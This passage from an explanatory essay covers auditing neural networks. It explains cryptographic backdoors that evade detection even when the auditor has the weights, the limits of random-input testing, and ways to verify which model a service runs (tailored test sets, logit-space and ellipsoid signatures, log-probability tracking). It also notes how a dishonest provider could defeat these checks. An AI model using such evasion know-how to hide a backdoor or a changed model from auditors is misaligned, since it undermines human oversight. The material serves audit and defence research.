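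A signature hides the backdoor much better than a narrow hat would, because making the signature slightly longer enormously increases the search time. Queries do not help anyone who lacks the key, as with the networks that compute pseudorandom functions.

This is a strong argument for giving auditors the weights. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues make the general case in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With the weights, an auditor can calculate how to change an input to make a harmful output more likely, examine the model's internal activity, and train the model further to bring out abilities that it does not normally show. For the hat

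ReLU(x − 0.24) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.25) + ReLU(x − 0.26),

the auditor can read the kinks at 0.24, 0.25 and 0.26 directly from the biases and test the function between them.

Even with the weights, an auditor can't answer every question about a network. For ReLU networks with one input and one hidden layer, an auditor can check every straight piece. With more inputs and layers, the number of pieces can grow exponentially. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case. Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction applies to a training method that draws the hidden weights at random. The attacker draws them from a slightly different distribution that contains a backdoor. Under a cryptographic assumption about lattices, no efficient test can tell the two distributions apart, even with the weights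 and the training data. That result covers simple networks with one hidden layer, and it isn't known to extend to language models.

Auditors who test a model by querying it can reply that they rarely aim for certainty about every input. If an auditor draws 3,000 inputs at random from realistic use and finds no failure, the failure rate is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure in 3,000 tests more than 95 percent of the time. This calculation applies to any architecture and does not require access to the weights. For ordinary errors, such as wrong answers to common medical questions, such a bound may be just what a regulator wants.

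A statistical guarantee from testing on random inputs is less useful when failures are rare but serious. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, a service that handles a billion requests a day could fail a million times a day. The guarantee offers no protection against backdoors, because the person who holds the key does not draw inputs at random. It also requires that the test inputs resemble those in later use and that the provider keeps running the same model.

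### Checking which model is running

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, a tailored dataset can show whether a deployed model still computes the same function. Suppose an auditor examines the weights of a network with five input variables and ten neurons, then uses Xia and Xu's construction to prepare 1,100 test inputs. Anyone can later send these inputs to the service. If all the outputs match those of the audited network and the architecture is unchanged, the service still computes the audited function on every possible input.

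A dishonest provider could get around this check by adding neurons. A provider who knows the list of test inputs could also recognise them and answer with the old network, so the auditor has to keep the list secret.

An owner can use the same check on a suspected copy of a network, though a few ordinary inputs are usually enough to prove copying. If an unrelated network had a one-in-a-million chance of matching the first six digits of one output, and the outputs were independent, its chance of matching ten outputs would be 10^−60. The tailored dataset also helps detect a network that matches on ordinary inputs but differs elsewhere.

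For language models, the last layer provides a more practical test. Two different models almost never have the same space of possible logits, so one complete list of output probabilities is enough to tell which of several known models produced it. Finlayson and colleagues could distinguish even successive versions of a model within a single training run. They add that if a service's outputs change but stay in the same space, the provider has probably changed a hidden instruction or retrained only part of the model. If the space itself changes, the provider has changed the last layer too.

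Anyone who has extracted the space can defeat this test by making up scores that lie in it. Scores that lie on the ellipsoid are much harder to forge, as Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) explain in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. For a model with a hidden width of 8,192, fitting the ellipsoid takes about 33.6 million outputs, which they estimate would cost over $16 million. The calculation would then take thousands of years with their program. They suggest that providers could give the ellipsoid to a trusted third party. If a user complained about a harmful answer and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check whether the answer's scores lie on the ellipsoid.

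Both tests need probabilities for a large part of the vocabulary, which few services return. Tracking a few log probabilities over time requires much less data. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports one change in xAI's Grok 4 between July and October 2025 and one in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service between June and December. The method doesn't identify the cause of a change, because new software or hardware can also shift the probabilities. On another service, the tokens once changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because only the way of splitting text into tokens had changed.

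All these checks identify an unmodified model. Someone who has taken an open model against the terms of its licence can retrain it slightly, which changes the outputs and moves the ellipsoid. To recognise a modified copy, some owners train the model to give an unusual response to a secret input. Like other backdoors, this works because someone who does not know the secret input is unlikely to find it by testing. The response has to survive further training, and it identifies only copies of the weights. If a student is trained on the model's ordinary answers, its training data does not include the secret input, so nothing trains it to give the response.
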